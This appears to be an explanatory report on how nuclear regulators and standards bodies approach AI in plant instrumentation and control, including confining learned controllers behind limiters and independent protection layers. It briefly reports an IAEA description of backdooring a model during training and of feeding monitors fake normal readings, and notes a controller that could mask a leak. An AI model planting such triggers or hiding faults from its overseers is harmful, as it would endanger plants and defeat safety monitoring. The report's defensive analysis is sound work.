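According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, the sandbox group did not think anyone could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure would have significant consequences, the group recommended setting the probability of failure to one. This is stricter than ONR's rule for ordinary software, which gets some credit even without a special justification. It is similar to how the NRC includes a common-cause failure in a plant's risk model.

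The group also wanted developers to lock the algorithm before use. It thought a system that keeps learning was unlikely to be justifiable in any safety operation, partly because plants need controlled procedures for every modification. A plant that moves a model to a new task should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise.

The group was less sure about the people using the model. It thought users should begin with a "spirit of distrust" toward the model, but expected that an operator might eventually have to justify overruling it. If a plant punished operators more for wrongly overruling the model than for wrongly accepting its output, they would soon lose that distrust.

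### The 2025–26 sandbox: welds and waste

A government fund paid £261,028 for a second sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, according to ONR (2025). This time the companies brought more detailed proposals, all for frozen models with a single task.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want a model to read radiographs of welds. The model would clear most films and flag those with serious defects. A radiographer would review every flagged film but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard.

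Suppose there are 10,000 films and 100 show serious defects. A model that just meets the target would wrongly clear ten of those 100, and a radiographer who rechecked one cleared film in ten would find about one of the ten. A radiographer who read every film and met the same standard would also miss about ten. The proposal could therefore match present practice with much less work, if the model does as well on real welds as in tests.

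However, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes models that the developers trained and tested only on images of defects. Such a test cannot show how often a model flags a sound weld. If it flagged 10% of the 9,900 sound welds, the radiographer would have to read 990 needless films along with the 90 that show real defects, and the saving would shrink.

High manufacturing quality also makes defects rare, so developers may need artificial images or data from other industries. The operator would have to show that either kind resembles data from its own welds.

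The other proposals came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites. One model would use video of falling drops of radioactive sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, then advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. Another would pick out items of intermediate-level waste from less radioactive waste.

The sorting model recognizes about 80% of the items it should, whereas the existing manual process has put no waste in the wrong category. A gamma detector that uses no AI would check the items the model picks out, but that check alone would not find the one in five that the model misses. Sending the missed items to the more expensive storage would waste money, while sending them out as low-level waste would be a safety and environmental failure. The interest in automated sorting comes from its potential savings, which the Nuclear Decommissioning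 Authority, the body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, estimates at more than £400 million.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that this was not a formal regulatory position and that compliance would depend on the systems' detailed design. ONR also concluded that the project had confirmed that Britain's goal-setting approach was suitable. The evidence for that is thin, because ONR was judging its own approach in a project meant to speed up the use of AI, and neither proposed use had to pass a real assessment.

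An operator that buys a model remains legally accountable for it, but the vendor may treat the training data as a trade secret. The operator therefore needs a contract that gives it the right to see the evidence and to be told of any update. It also needs staff who know enough to question the vendor, and the British nuclear industry has few of them.

ONR also suggested starting with strict controls and relaxing them as operating records accumulate. That works only if designers plan for it, because a manual check is hard to add to a waste plant built without room for one. ONR planned to revisit the two uses with the companies in early 2027. It has also contributed to RegLab, an international exercise. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) covers RegLab's first report, which is on real-time plant monitoring.

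### A route toward harder uses

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the latest research commissioned by ONR, proposes an order in which to proceed. It rates the risk of an AI system in instrumentation and control by the system's autonomy, its effect on safety functions, and whether anyone would notice a failure.

The three regulators' scheme does not include the last factor, whether a failure can be detected. Suppose a learned sensor estimates the pressure in a reactor that is actually at 2,300 psig. An operator or a simple limit check will catch a reading of zero at once, but nobody has a reason to question a reading of 2,235, the normal value. Adelard rates an undetectable failure with a minor effect on safety as a medium risk, and a detectable one with the same effect as low. Adelard leaves out how often failures happen because that is so hard to estimate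 for a learned model.

Adelard would begin with uses that cannot interfere with safety functions, such as predicting when to replace a part. It would then move to models that perform safety-related jobs within strict limits, including a trip function that uses machine learning and is backed up by a conventional system or an operator. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI systems with modest reliability claims within one to five years and critical systems within three to ten, though it says the timing depends on research and industry demand. In March 2026, it judged that the industry was still early in the initial phase.

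Predictive maintenance is one of the easier cases for regulators only when it adds maintenance work, such as replacing a bearing early, and not when a plant uses it to skip safety tests.

Adelard also suggests that, for AI systems, ONR consider replacing the two-part argument with more detailed claims about particular properties of the system. There is a good case for this, because showing excellence in production means checking each stage of development against the one before, which is hard when training produces the final program in one step. A safety case could instead claim that the model's training data cover a stated range and that something else takes over when inputs fall outside it.

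The companion report, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), assumes frozen models for most of its analysis. To justify a model that keeps learning, an operator would have to show that every change that learning might make to the model is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

### Canada

Canadian nuclear plant operators were interested in AI before their regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), had worked out what to require. They wanted to use a model's predictions to decide when to replace parts. The CNSC saw a regulatory risk because regulators knew so little about the technology, and it commissioned a study that ran from February 2021 to April 2023 and cost $225,000.

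The CNSC's summary, *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, groups the difficulties under reliability, trustworthiness and security, and recommends a regulatory framework that addresses all three. These headings don't specify what evidence would resolve the difficulties.

Canada's requirements for digital systems are more specific. The main document is REGDOC-2.5.2, *Design of Reactor Facilities*, which the three regulators list among the standards relevant to AI. It requires developers to verify software at each step of development and then validate the finished system. Canadian regulators also have experience from Darlington, where they held up a finished plant until reviewers had compared the code with tables of requirements. An applicant with a neural network could validate the finished system by testing it, but would have little evidence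 to verify the earlier development steps.

The CNSC's working group on new technologies is the first point of contact for companies with such proposals. *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (Churchill, 2024) reported that the three regulators were considering another joint paper, on AI combined with digital twins, robotics, remote operation or security.

### France and Germany

The NRC's work with France and Germany concerns the regulators' own use of AI. Its partners are ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, and GRS, a German organization that does safety research and advises the government. According to the NRC, the three are writing a framework for using language processing in nuclear oversight, with case studies from each. The NRC's case study covers sorting and analyzing the written reports that plants file after something goes wrong, with experts still making the judgments.

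A mistake there could delay the discovery that several plants have the same faulty valve, but it would not make the valve open or close. The project is therefore weak evidence of what French or German authorities would accept in plant control. It may still affect reactor instruments indirectly, since regulators use reports of past failures when deciding which shared faults are credible.

### The same pump monitor in three countries

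A plant might want to use a frozen neural network to judge the health of an emergency cooling pump, so that it can test the pump less often. None of the regulators' general documents covers this exact case, so any comparison of how they would treat it is an inference from those documents.

| Regulator | Where the plant would start | What it would have to show | Likely sticking point |
|---|---|---|---|
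| NRC (United States) | The testing code and technical specifications that set the test interval | The monitor catches enough faults to justify a longer interval | No agreed list of what a complete application contains |
| ONR (Britain) | Its own safety case | Risk stays as low as reasonably practicable, compared with options that do not use AI | No accepted reliability figure for the network |
| CNSC (Canada) | Its license and the design requirements for digital equipment | The monitor is reliable, trustworthy and secure | Verifying a model that has no intermediate design steps |

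The British sticking point could determine whether the monitor saves any tests. If the plant now tests every three months, the longest interval it could adopt without becoming less safe is three months divided by the share of faults that the monitor misses. If the plant follows the 2023 sandbox and assumes that the monitor always fails, the interval stays at three months. If ONR gave the network the credit that ordinary software gets without a special justification, the plant could assume that the monitor catches seven faults in ten, and the interval could grow to ten months.

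The more recent British advice suggests running the monitor alongside the existing tests until its record justifies a longer interval between tests. For a pump that rarely fails, building that record could take decades unless operators pooled their data.

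## What have the IAEA, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the standards bodies produced?

No international document on machine learning settles any of the questions once for a vendor that has to take the same pump monitor through three national reviews. The international work consists of a safety guide that assumes conventional software, several publications of advice, a mock review of an imaginary monitor, and some early work on standards. The bodies behind this work do not license plants, so their documents count only where a national regulator adopts them or a buyer writes them into a contract.

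### How much weight an IAEA document carries

The IAEA's safety standards have three levels. Fundamentals set out principles, requirements state what a plant must achieve, and guides recommend how to achieve it. *The Development of the New Idea Safety Guide* (Johnson and Duchac, 2017) points out that the standards don't bind the agency's member states, but a state can write them into its own rules. Canada largely did this in REGDOC-2.5.2, which draws on the IAEA's requirements.

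The IAEA's technical reports have a lower status than its safety guides. They collect experience and good practice, and the agency states in them that the recommendations are experts' opinions, not a consensus of member states. An applicant can cite a safety guide as an international benchmark, and an inspector can ask why a design departs from it, but a technical report doesn't have enough authority for either use.

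The most relevant safety guide is the IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), known as SSG-39. It replaced guides from 2000 and 2002, mainly because computers had developed so much since then. Its software recommendations are meant for programs that people write from a specification, and a neural network would satisfy some of them easily and others hardly at all.

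Under SSG-39, a safety system should behave deterministically, meaning that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same outputs within a guaranteed time. A frozen neural network can easily do this because it performs the same number of multiplications whatever the input, but its outputs may still be wrong.

Traceability is much harder. Developers should be able to follow each requirement through the design to the code and the tests, and to check each stage of the work against the one before. If a requirement is to trip the reactor after a small pipe break, the developer of a network could point to the training examples and tests that include small breaks, but not to the part of the network that implements the requirement. A reviewer might accept the link to the data as a partial substitute, but SSG-39 gives no basis for deciding whether that is enough.

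The guide supports a set of design requirements, SSR-2/1. One of these requires designers to provide a diverse means of performing an essential safety function if they cannot show with high confidence that computer-based equipment is reliable enough for it. The American, British and Canadian regulators agree that nobody can yet quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so this requirement would probably apply to a learned reactor trip. The IAEA's requirements therefore do not forbid a neural network in a protection system, but the safety claim would rest on the diverse backup. The owner would need some other reason for including the network, such as its ability to recognize certain accidents earlier than a fixed limit can.

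### The 2025 report on AI in power plants

After a 2021 meeting on AI in fields from medicine to safeguards, the IAEA published an overview of the whole area. Its main work on power plants is a technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025. An international committee of specialists from industry, laboratories and regulators wrote the report and used the NRC's levels of autonomy as a common scale.

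Most of the uses it covers are still in pilot phases, but a few are further along. Operators of boiling-water reactors already use a machine-learning model to help plan which fuel to load. It predicts moisture carryover, the water droplets that steam carries out of the reactor, which can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. In weld inspection, the IAEA cites a trial at a US plant in which software cut data analysis from four days to four hours.

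Two examples are closer to I&C. Researchers trained a separate neural network for each of a group of cooling sensors at Egypt's second research reactor. When a sensor's reading disagrees with its network's estimate, the system flags the sensor and sends the estimate to the monitoring equipment in place of the reading. Replacing the reading deserves closer review than flagging the sensor, because it changes what operators see instead of leaving the decision to a technician. Another group tested a fault-diagnosis aid with real crews on a full-scope simulator and reported positive results for the crews' performance.

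An annex from the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company describes how a plant might connect many such tools. Plant data would flow in one direction, from the control equipment to the systems for emergency support and plant management. Another system would analyze the data for the control room. Operators would still make the decisions, and the conventional control system would carry out their commands.

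The IAEA also warns that an economic gain in one task may disappear if the model needs full supervision or fits badly into existing work. This is an obstacle because a cautious regulator would ask for full supervision at the start.

### Advice on data and testing

The most useful part for a reviewer is the advice on data sources, in which the IAEA rates each source by how well it suits each stage of development.

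| Source of data | Training and tuning the model | Final testing |
|---|---|---|
| Records from operating plants | Preferred | Preferred |
| Laboratory experiments | Preferred | Needs some justification that they resemble the plant |
| Simulators and other artificial sources | Preferred | Not ideal; needs a stronger justification |
| Sources nobody has checked, such as public datasets | Needs some justification | Needs some justification |

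By this standard, the tests of the NRC's own pump monitor were the weakest kind, because all its data came from a simulator. A developer who has to use simulated tests should also show that the model is not reacting to quirks of the simulation.

If some of the test data come from real plants, the IAEA wants developers to report the results on those data separately. Suppose a fault detector is tested on 900 simulated faults and 100 real ones, and finds 891 of the simulated faults and 60 of the real ones. Its overall score is 95%, but it misses 40% of the real faults.

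The advice is nearly impossible to follow for a protection system because there are hardly any records of real accidents. The IAEA suggests breaking equipment in a laboratory to collect failure data. This works for a pump bearing and, to a limited extent, for a pipe break in a scaled-down test loop.

The IAEA strongly recommends pooling data between plants, which would help with rarer faults. It suggests approaching decommissioned plants while someone can still find their records, and building shared test sets so that buyers can compare products. But a vendor can train on a public test set, by accident or deliberately, which makes the score a poor measure of the product. Someone would have to keep part of the data secret, and the IAEA does not propose who.

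The word "validation" can also cause confusion. In machine learning, "validation data" are the examples developers use to tune a model's settings, whereas in nuclear engineering, validation means showing that the finished system does its job. A vendor who reports good validation results may mean only the model's score on the tuning examples.

The IAEA warns that a perfect test score is not achievable in practice and usually indicates a problem with the test data. This is good advice for large tests but too strong for small ones, where an imperfect model can score perfectly by luck.

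It is less critical of its own plan for handing over responsibility. A system could start by making recommendations alongside the existing method, then act under supervision, and finally run without people if it performs well. This plan suits a task that comes up every day, but not a reactor trip. At a reactor that trips once every two years, a machine-learning trip system running in parallel would face only five demands in ten years, and a system that fails on 45% of demands would have about a 5% chance of handling all five.

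### Advice on dealing with regulators

The IAEA tells plants to talk to their regulator early, even when a model does not seem to affect the licensing basis. It lists three questions to settle: whether the model changes that basis, affects plant safety, or changes the safety class of any equipment.

Plants could easily overlook the last of these. Suppose a network is used to estimate the condition of an emergency cooling pump, partly from a cheap thermometer that is not safety-related. If the plant drops pump tests because of the network's output, a faulty thermometer could hide a worn pump. The thermometer may then need a higher safety class and the testing and paperwork that come with it, which would reduce the savings expected from the network.

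The IAEA is more optimistic about retraining, writing that it should not affect the licensing basis unless it significantly changes what the tool does or its effect on safety. But a plant can know whether retraining has done so only after repeating the tests, including those for rare faults, on the new version.

### What the IAEA has left for later

The report leaves the safety and security aspects of AI to "a dedicated IAEA publication". The agency does not seem to have issued that publication, even as a draft, by early December 2026.

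The exclusion is incomplete, and the remaining passages on safety are not fully consistent. The IAEA discusses an AI system for reactor control that works within strict limits, but elsewhere recommends isolating AI systems from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control". It also says that if an AI system used for emergency shutdown fails, a redundant manual or automatic backup should take over. An automatic backup would also have to be diverse. SSR-2/1 and SSG-39 are better sources for what the IAEA expects of a learned safety function.

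A newer IAEA book, *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems and Other Advanced Digital Technologies* (March 2026), is about improving plant performance, including availability and the flexibility to change power, so it does not fill the gap either. It is not a safety standard, because it belongs to the same series as the AI report.

The 2025 report describes how an attacker might hide a "backdoor" in a model during training, so that a chosen input later produces a chosen output, or alter a steam flow and feed the monitors synthetic readings that look normal. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, the agency has started a separate coordinated research project to find such weaknesses, develop protections and train specialists. Research organizations had until November 30, 2025, to propose work. Projects of this kind usually take several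 years, and the IAEA would still have to turn the research into guidance.

### RegLab: a mock case for a plant-wide monitor

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, through which more than thirty countries cooperate on nuclear policy and research, has tried a more practical approach. Its RegLab project brings regulators, plant operators and technology companies together to work through a hypothetical application. A 2024 pilot looked at AI that decides on plant maintenance and AI that writes safety documents. The first full cycle ran from August to October 2025 and included a workshop in Toronto. Its report appeared in April 2026.

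The participants chose a system that monitors live data from many sensors for departures from the plant's normal behavior. Nuclear News reported that they began with a short problem statement, developed it into a use case, and wrote a mock safety, security, safeguards and environmental case, which they then examined over two workshops. Safeguards are the measures that show nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

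It makes sense to put all four subjects in one case. Sending plant data to an outside computing center might improve safety by helping the model find faults sooner, but it might also give attackers a way in. Separate teams writing separate cases could each approve their own part without weighing the benefit against the risk.

Monitoring the whole plant also makes false alarms a bigger concern. If the system checks 1,000 sensors once a minute, it makes 1.44 million checks a day. With a one in a million chance of a false alarm per check, operators would see between one and two false alarms a day on average. Reducing that to one a month would require a chance of about one in 43 million per check.

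According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants saw possible gains in safety margins, early warning and cost. Explainability was one of the two main difficulties they identified. They agreed that a system has to show how it reached a result in a form that someone can measure and audit, and that uses with high safety stakes also need defense-in-depth.

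The argument for that conclusion is that an explanation is available only when the monitor raises an alert. The explanation can list the sensors that caused the alert, and an engineer can check whether they make sense together. When the monitor misses a fault, there is nothing to explain, and other layers of protection have to deal with the fault.

The other difficulty was data, because a large amount is not enough for a safety case. The participants wanted evidence that the data are of good quality, properly controlled and representative of the plant. The NRC's 14 requirements for on-line monitoring and the IAEA's 2025 report contain similar expectations.

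They recommended setting up working groups to write good-practice guidance. The groups would cover:

- standards for verifying and validating AI
- practical boundaries on where plants should use it
- ways to manage the remaining risk through defense-in-depth
- training for developers and plant staff
- common labels and categories for data, so that plants can combine their records

The participants agreed on a list of what an application should address, but not yet on the standards for judging one. No regulator had to accept or reject anything, and the result is not binding.

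RegLab's advantage over the earlier paper by the American, British and Canadian regulators is its wider membership. The safety authorities of France, Japan and Spain also support the project, as does South Korea's atomic energy research institute. The IAEA's innovation network and EPRI cooperate on it. The list of supporting organizations includes none from Russia or from China, which is building more reactors than any other country.

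According to agency slides on the NRC website, three more cycles should follow in 2026 and 2027, covering AI in operational support, AI that helps write or check safety cases, and cybersecurity.

### Is there a nuclear standard for AI?

No binding nuclear standard specific to AI seems to exist, either from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or from the IEEE.

The IEC's nuclear I&C committee, SC 45A, has come closest to producing a standard on AI. According to iTeh Standards' *SC 45A*, its standards put the IAEA's principles into technical detail under an agreement between the IEC and the IAEA. In May 2023 the committee published IEC TR 63468, a technical report on AI. A technical report only provides information, whereas an IEC standard sets requirements that a supplier must meet to claim compliance, and a regulator or buyer can make that compliance compulsory.

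The IEC report *Nuclear facilities* (2023) explains the main kinds of AI and lists possible uses, including virtual sensors, "intelligent control", anomaly detection and support for operators' decisions. It concentrates on uses that are not safety-related, because the technology is still changing and regulators have not yet established a framework for it, but it does not rule out safety uses later. The rest of the report sets out a plan for the committee, proposing a structure for a future series of AI standards and a new working group to write them.

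The IEC report's definitions show why common standards would help. Following a general AI standard, the report reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own operating domain or goal without outside control. A frozen network that trips the reactor cannot do that, so it would count as automatic. On the NRC's scale, the same network would be at the top level, "fully autonomous". A vendor selling in several countries could correctly describe one product both ways and confuse reviewers.

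The first requirements may come from BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* on explainability, which the British standards body posted for comment. It proposes a technical specification, which the IEC uses when a subject is too young for a full standard but which can still contain requirements. The proposers argue that general standards on explainable AI assume a different development process from the one the nuclear industry follows. However, the specification would not apply to I&C important to safety, where a regulator would most want it.

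The IEEE published a general guide to explainable AI in 2024, and its nuclear criteria in IEEE 603 apply to a safety system whatever technology it uses. *A Review of Standards for Artificial Intelligence Compliance* (2026), which deals with nuclear control systems, compares rules for industrial control with general rules for AI. An applicant would similarly have to combine the two sets of rules, and the NRC's working group has found that the general AI standards do not readily address the gaps in the agency's guidance.

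Weld inspection is ahead of reactor control in guidance on machine learning. In 2021 the European Network for Inspection and Qualification issued a recommended practice for qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning. It is not binding, but it gives inspection companies nuclear guidance to work from. The developer of a reactor trip system that uses machine learning would have to start from IEC 60880, the standard for software that performs the most important safety functions. Like SSG-39, it is written for programs that reviewers can check against a specification.

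## Can a model that cannot be fully verified be confined so that the plant stays safe?

Reviewers who cannot check a neural network against a specification might still accept it if the equipment around it keeps its errors from doing harm. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden research project in Norway asks whether a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Bye presented the paper at a risk-assessment conference that July and credits the question to a 2025 proposal by R. Winther.

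According to Bye, a plant might use AI for many purposes if its safety claim rests on conventional systems and the AI is confined in a known way. For example, a chemical company tested a learned controller for holding the level in a tank, which a standard controller could not do. Such a controller has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended use, and a backup safety system deals with the consequences if it fails.

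### Four layers around a pressure controller

Consider a pressurized-water reactor whose owner wants a learned model to run the pressurizer's heaters and sprays. A confined design would have four layers:

1. The learned controller reads the pressure and a few other signals, then outputs a heater power and a spray valve position. It has no connection to the relief valves, the control rods or the trip limits.
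2. A limiter, which is a small conventional circuit or program, checks that each command arrives on time, is within a fixed range and does not change too fast, and that the pressure is inside a set band. It blocks any command that fails a check.
3. After a blocked command, a conventional controller takes over and stays in charge until an operator switches back.
4. The protection system trips the reactor at 1,865 or 2,385 psig. It uses its own sensors and logic and receives nothing from the other layers, which goes further than General Design Criterion 24 requires.

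Most of the verification effort goes into the limiter. It makes four yes-or-no checks, so engineers can test it as exhaustively as a two-out-of-four vote. They also have to choose the band correctly. If the heaters can raise the pressure by at most *r* psi a second, and the conventional controller needs *t* seconds to stop the rise, the limiter must act at or below 2,385 − *rt* psig. If *r* were 2 and *t* were 25, for example, that would be 2,335 psig. The relief valves open at that pressure, so a designer would choose a lower limit.

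The value of *r* comes from the size of the heaters, so the calculation holds however badly the model behaves. Purdue University's *Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182* (2017) contains a similar argument for a small research reactor. Purdue assumed that the control system pulled every rod out of the core instantly while the reactor ran at 18 kilowatts, which is its 12-kilowatt limit plus 50% for instrument error. Power would then grow by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every second. A trip that took one second would stop it at 18 × *e* = 48.9 kilowatts, and one that took 1.6 seconds would stop it at 89.2. Even then, the water at the fuel plate Purdue analyzed would not start to boil, and the same argument would cover a learned controller.

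### How often would the plant need its last layer?

A power plant can rarely show that the worst possible controller is harmless, so it also has to consider how often the controller causes trouble. The rate at which the protection system fails when needed is the number of demands per year times its probability of failure on demand (pfd). With a pfd of one in 10,000 and one demand every ten years, that is

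0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

A poor controller that upsets the plant badly enough to cause two demands a year on the protection system raises the rate twentyfold, even though that system is unchanged.

| Arrangement | Demands on the protection system | It fails when needed about once in |
|---|---|---|
| Good conventional controller | One in ten years | 100,000 years |
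| Poor learned controller | Two a year | 5,000 years |
| The same learned controller, with a limiter and fallback that stop 95% of the extra demands | About one in five years | 50,000 years |

Not every such failure would damage the core, because plants have other ways to shut down. Confinement limits the harm the controller can do, but the plant's risk analysis would still have to include the controller.

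Confinement makes the evidence much easier to collect. Suppose a regulator would accept one extra demand per century from the controller, a 10% increase. Showing this with 95% confidence from operating records alone would take about 300 reactor-years without one. If the limiter and fallback stop 99% of bad commands, the controller can issue one bad command a year, and about three years without a bad command would support that rate. Confirming the 99% figure would take 299 tests without a failure. Both the operating record and the tests are feasible, as long as the limiter works as well on the controller's real mistakes as on the ones the testers thought of.

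### The error that every layer shared

Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, produces about as much heat as six electric kettles and started up in 1962 with vacuum-tube instruments. Purdue asked the NRC in February 2017 for permission to replace them and hoped for an answer that August. The NRC approved the request on April 1, 2019, after six supplements to the application. The approval covered neutron detectors, cabling, safety channels, equipment racks and the control console (Montgomery, 2019, *Purdue University*). The NRC also required tests of the protection and control systems before restart. POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* describes the result as the first fully digital I&C system at a US reactor.

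Nothing in the system was learned. In automatic mode, a conventional controller moves one rod to hold the power within 5% of a target, and lowers all the rods if the power leaves that band. Purdue's application describes further layers:

| Response | Trigger: rate of power rise | Trigger: power | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot raise a rod | 6.6% a second | None | Control computer |
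| Motors drive all the rods in | 8% a second | 11 kW | Control computer |
| Magnets release the two safety rods | 14% a second | 12 kW | Protection channels |

The current that holds up the safety rods runs through the protection channels, the control computer and the manual trip buttons in series. The control computer can therefore cause a trip but cannot prevent one. Purdue wrote that this arrangement "eliminates the possibility of systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures". Purdue expected instrument errors of about 1% and called its 50% allowance exceedingly conservative.

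However, the control and protection systems shared the neutron detectors, and Purdue returned the reactor to service in August 2019 before finishing the required tests. According to NRC's *Purdue University Reactor* (2021), errors in the calibration calculations made the instruments show about a third of the true power. Over the next year, operators unknowingly ran the reactor above its legal limit several times.

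With that error, a trip set at 12 kilowatts would not have occurred until power reached about 36 kilowatts. In Purdue's worst-case calculation, power rises from 36 to 98 kilowatts in one second, which is more than Purdue's analysis had covered. No such surge happened, and Purdue says the core cannot reach the fuel temperature set as its safety limit.

Purdue had to run the reactor to recalibrate the instruments, but its license did not allow operation with uncalibrated instruments, so the NRC had to change the license first. In February 2021, after the recalibration, PUR-1 again exceeded its power limit but not its safety limit, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021).

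A learned controller would have held the wrong power just as steadily as the operators did. A limiter, a fallback controller and a protection system that all read those detectors would have missed the error, so at least one layer has to measure something different. Power plants can compare their neutron detector readings with the heat that the water carries away, and a confined design should make that comparison independently of the model.

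### Harmful commands that pass every check

A series of commands can cause damage even if each one is acceptable. A controller that alternates between heaters and cold spray would keep the pressure within its band while repeatedly heating and cooling the spray nozzle, which could eventually crack. The limiter would need to restrict the number of cycles as well as each command.

A limiter can also act when it shouldn't. Each needless switch to the conventional controller disturbs the plant slightly, and if this happens every week, the staff will want to widen the band in which the model is allowed to operate. A wider band leaves the conventional controller less time to respond.

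The protection system may also face demands unlike those in its tests. A capable controller could mask a slow leak for longer by adding heat to keep the pressure normal, so that the plant has less water when it trips than any test assumed. If one in twenty of the two demands a year were of this kind, and the protection system failed on 1% of those, it would fail when needed about once in 840 years instead of once in 5,000.

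If a model keeps learning, its past record no longer applies to the current version. A worst-case argument like Purdue's still holds, because it assumes nothing about how well the controller behaves. Any argument that relies on the controller behaving reasonably well needs either a frozen model or new evidence after each change.

Bye also warns of hidden links between systems that look separate. A familiar example is maintenance, where a mistake can leave a fault that appears only in an accident. Engineers could also create a link that no wiring diagram would show by using the same simulator to train the controller and to choose the limiter's band.

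### When operators trust the wrong advice

Many designs also count the operators as a layer of protection. Bye points out that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, which researchers call miscalibrated trust. Engineers, by contrast, often use "trust" to mean that a system performs well.

Suppose a diagnostic aid is right in 95% of events. Operators who always follow it are also right 95% of the time, but they add no protection, so a safety case should not count them as a separate layer. Operators who question the aid and catch half of its errors are right more often only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one in 38 of its correct answers. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but catching one error that would have led to an accident may justify wrongly rejecting many correct answers.

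Bye says AI engineers might consider 94% accuracy good, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Bye therefore suggests that a language model helping operators with a flood of alarms should add to their own analysis. If the model decided which alarms they saw, they would lose the information they needed to catch its mistakes.

A longer-term problem is that people who only monitor a plant for years may lose the skill to take over when needed. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight. Bye's "wild idea" is to have a language model mix good and bad advice at random, so that operators stay alert. That could work in a training simulator, but in a real emergency it would give operators wrong answers.

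### What the 2026 test controlled

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced on July 13 the remote test that Patel covered in September. Researchers in Idaho adjusted PUR-1's power without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand, using a system that linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia.

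Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe the rod they moved as a sealed plastic container of indium foils on a motorized arm. Moving it in the pool changes the reactor's power slightly, but it is not one of the reactor's three control rods. It belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. Readings from the reactor's instruments leave through a one-way link, and the remote system can send commands only to the rig.

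The researchers first used a digital control loop, which needs no machine learning. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. The laboratory's announcement does not make clear whether the model controlled the rod directly or through the loop, and it gives no figures comparing the two stages. The reactor's own rods, interlocks and trip channels remained conventional and could override both the loop and the model.

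The laboratory says the approach fits NRC requirements because it works alongside the safety systems without replacing them. It mentions no separate NRC approval for the test. Purdue's 2017 application says the NRC must approve any change to the control computer's interlocks, so connecting a learned model to the reactor's own rods would probably have needed a new review. The researchers avoided that question by using an extra rod, which is sensible for an experiment but makes the test a weak precedent.

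Chatzidakis (2026) outlines the Purdue team's wider design, which uses learned models to identify the reactor's state and reconstruct its sensor readings. Fixed rules then limit the possible actions, and another learned model forecasts the result of each one. A scoring system rules out actions that would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest. The fixed rules do confine the system, but the later check appears to rely on the forecast, so a wrong forecast could let a dangerous action through.

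Distance can delay or interrupt the data. Theos and colleagues want the whole cycle to take less than a second, and encrypting and sending the data takes about 0.39 seconds on average. If readings stop arriving, a program estimates the reactor's state from a physics model until they resume. It can also flag suspicious readings. In one example setting, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which would average 180 false alarms an hour at one check a second, so the program can also track how often alarms occur over time.

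### From 12 kilowatts to a power plant

A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, 250,000 times PUR-1's limit. A few hours after a trip, its fuel still gives off about 1% of full power, or 30 megawatts, compared with 120 watts for the same fraction at PUR-1. Dropping the rods practically ends an accident at PUR-1, which neither has nor needs emergency cooling. A power plant also needs pumps and valves to remove the heat, and a bad controller may already have disturbed some of them. We can therefore learn from PUR-1 whether a remote loop works and how it handles lost data, but very little about confining a controller at a power plant.

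Microreactors, which produce a few megawatts, are in between, and their developers have a strong reason to want autonomy. Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the economics depend on cutting operating costs through autonomous control. Suppose one control-room seat takes five people to staff around the clock, at $150,000 a year each. The seat adds about nine cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant running all year, and about $29 at a 3-megawatt plant.

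Most of the work on learned controllers for such reactors is still in simulation. UNM-ISNPS (2026), a University of New Mexico institute, trained neural networks to control a digital twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor designed to produce 1 to 10 megawatts of heat. The sodium circulates without pumps, and the institute calls the reactor "walk-away safe". *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for supervisory control, in which the model generally sets targets for ordinary controllers to carry out. This setup is easier to confine because a limiter only has to check a few slowly changing targets.

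Developers expect one control center to run many small reactors, according to Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. PUR-1's one-way link would not be enough, because commands from the center would have to reach the rods that run the reactor. The protection system would have to stay on site and work even with the link cut. If the reactors shared a controller, one bad update could also upset fifty of them on the same day, with a single crew to deal with them all. The owner would therefore need to try each update on one reactor before sending it to the rest.

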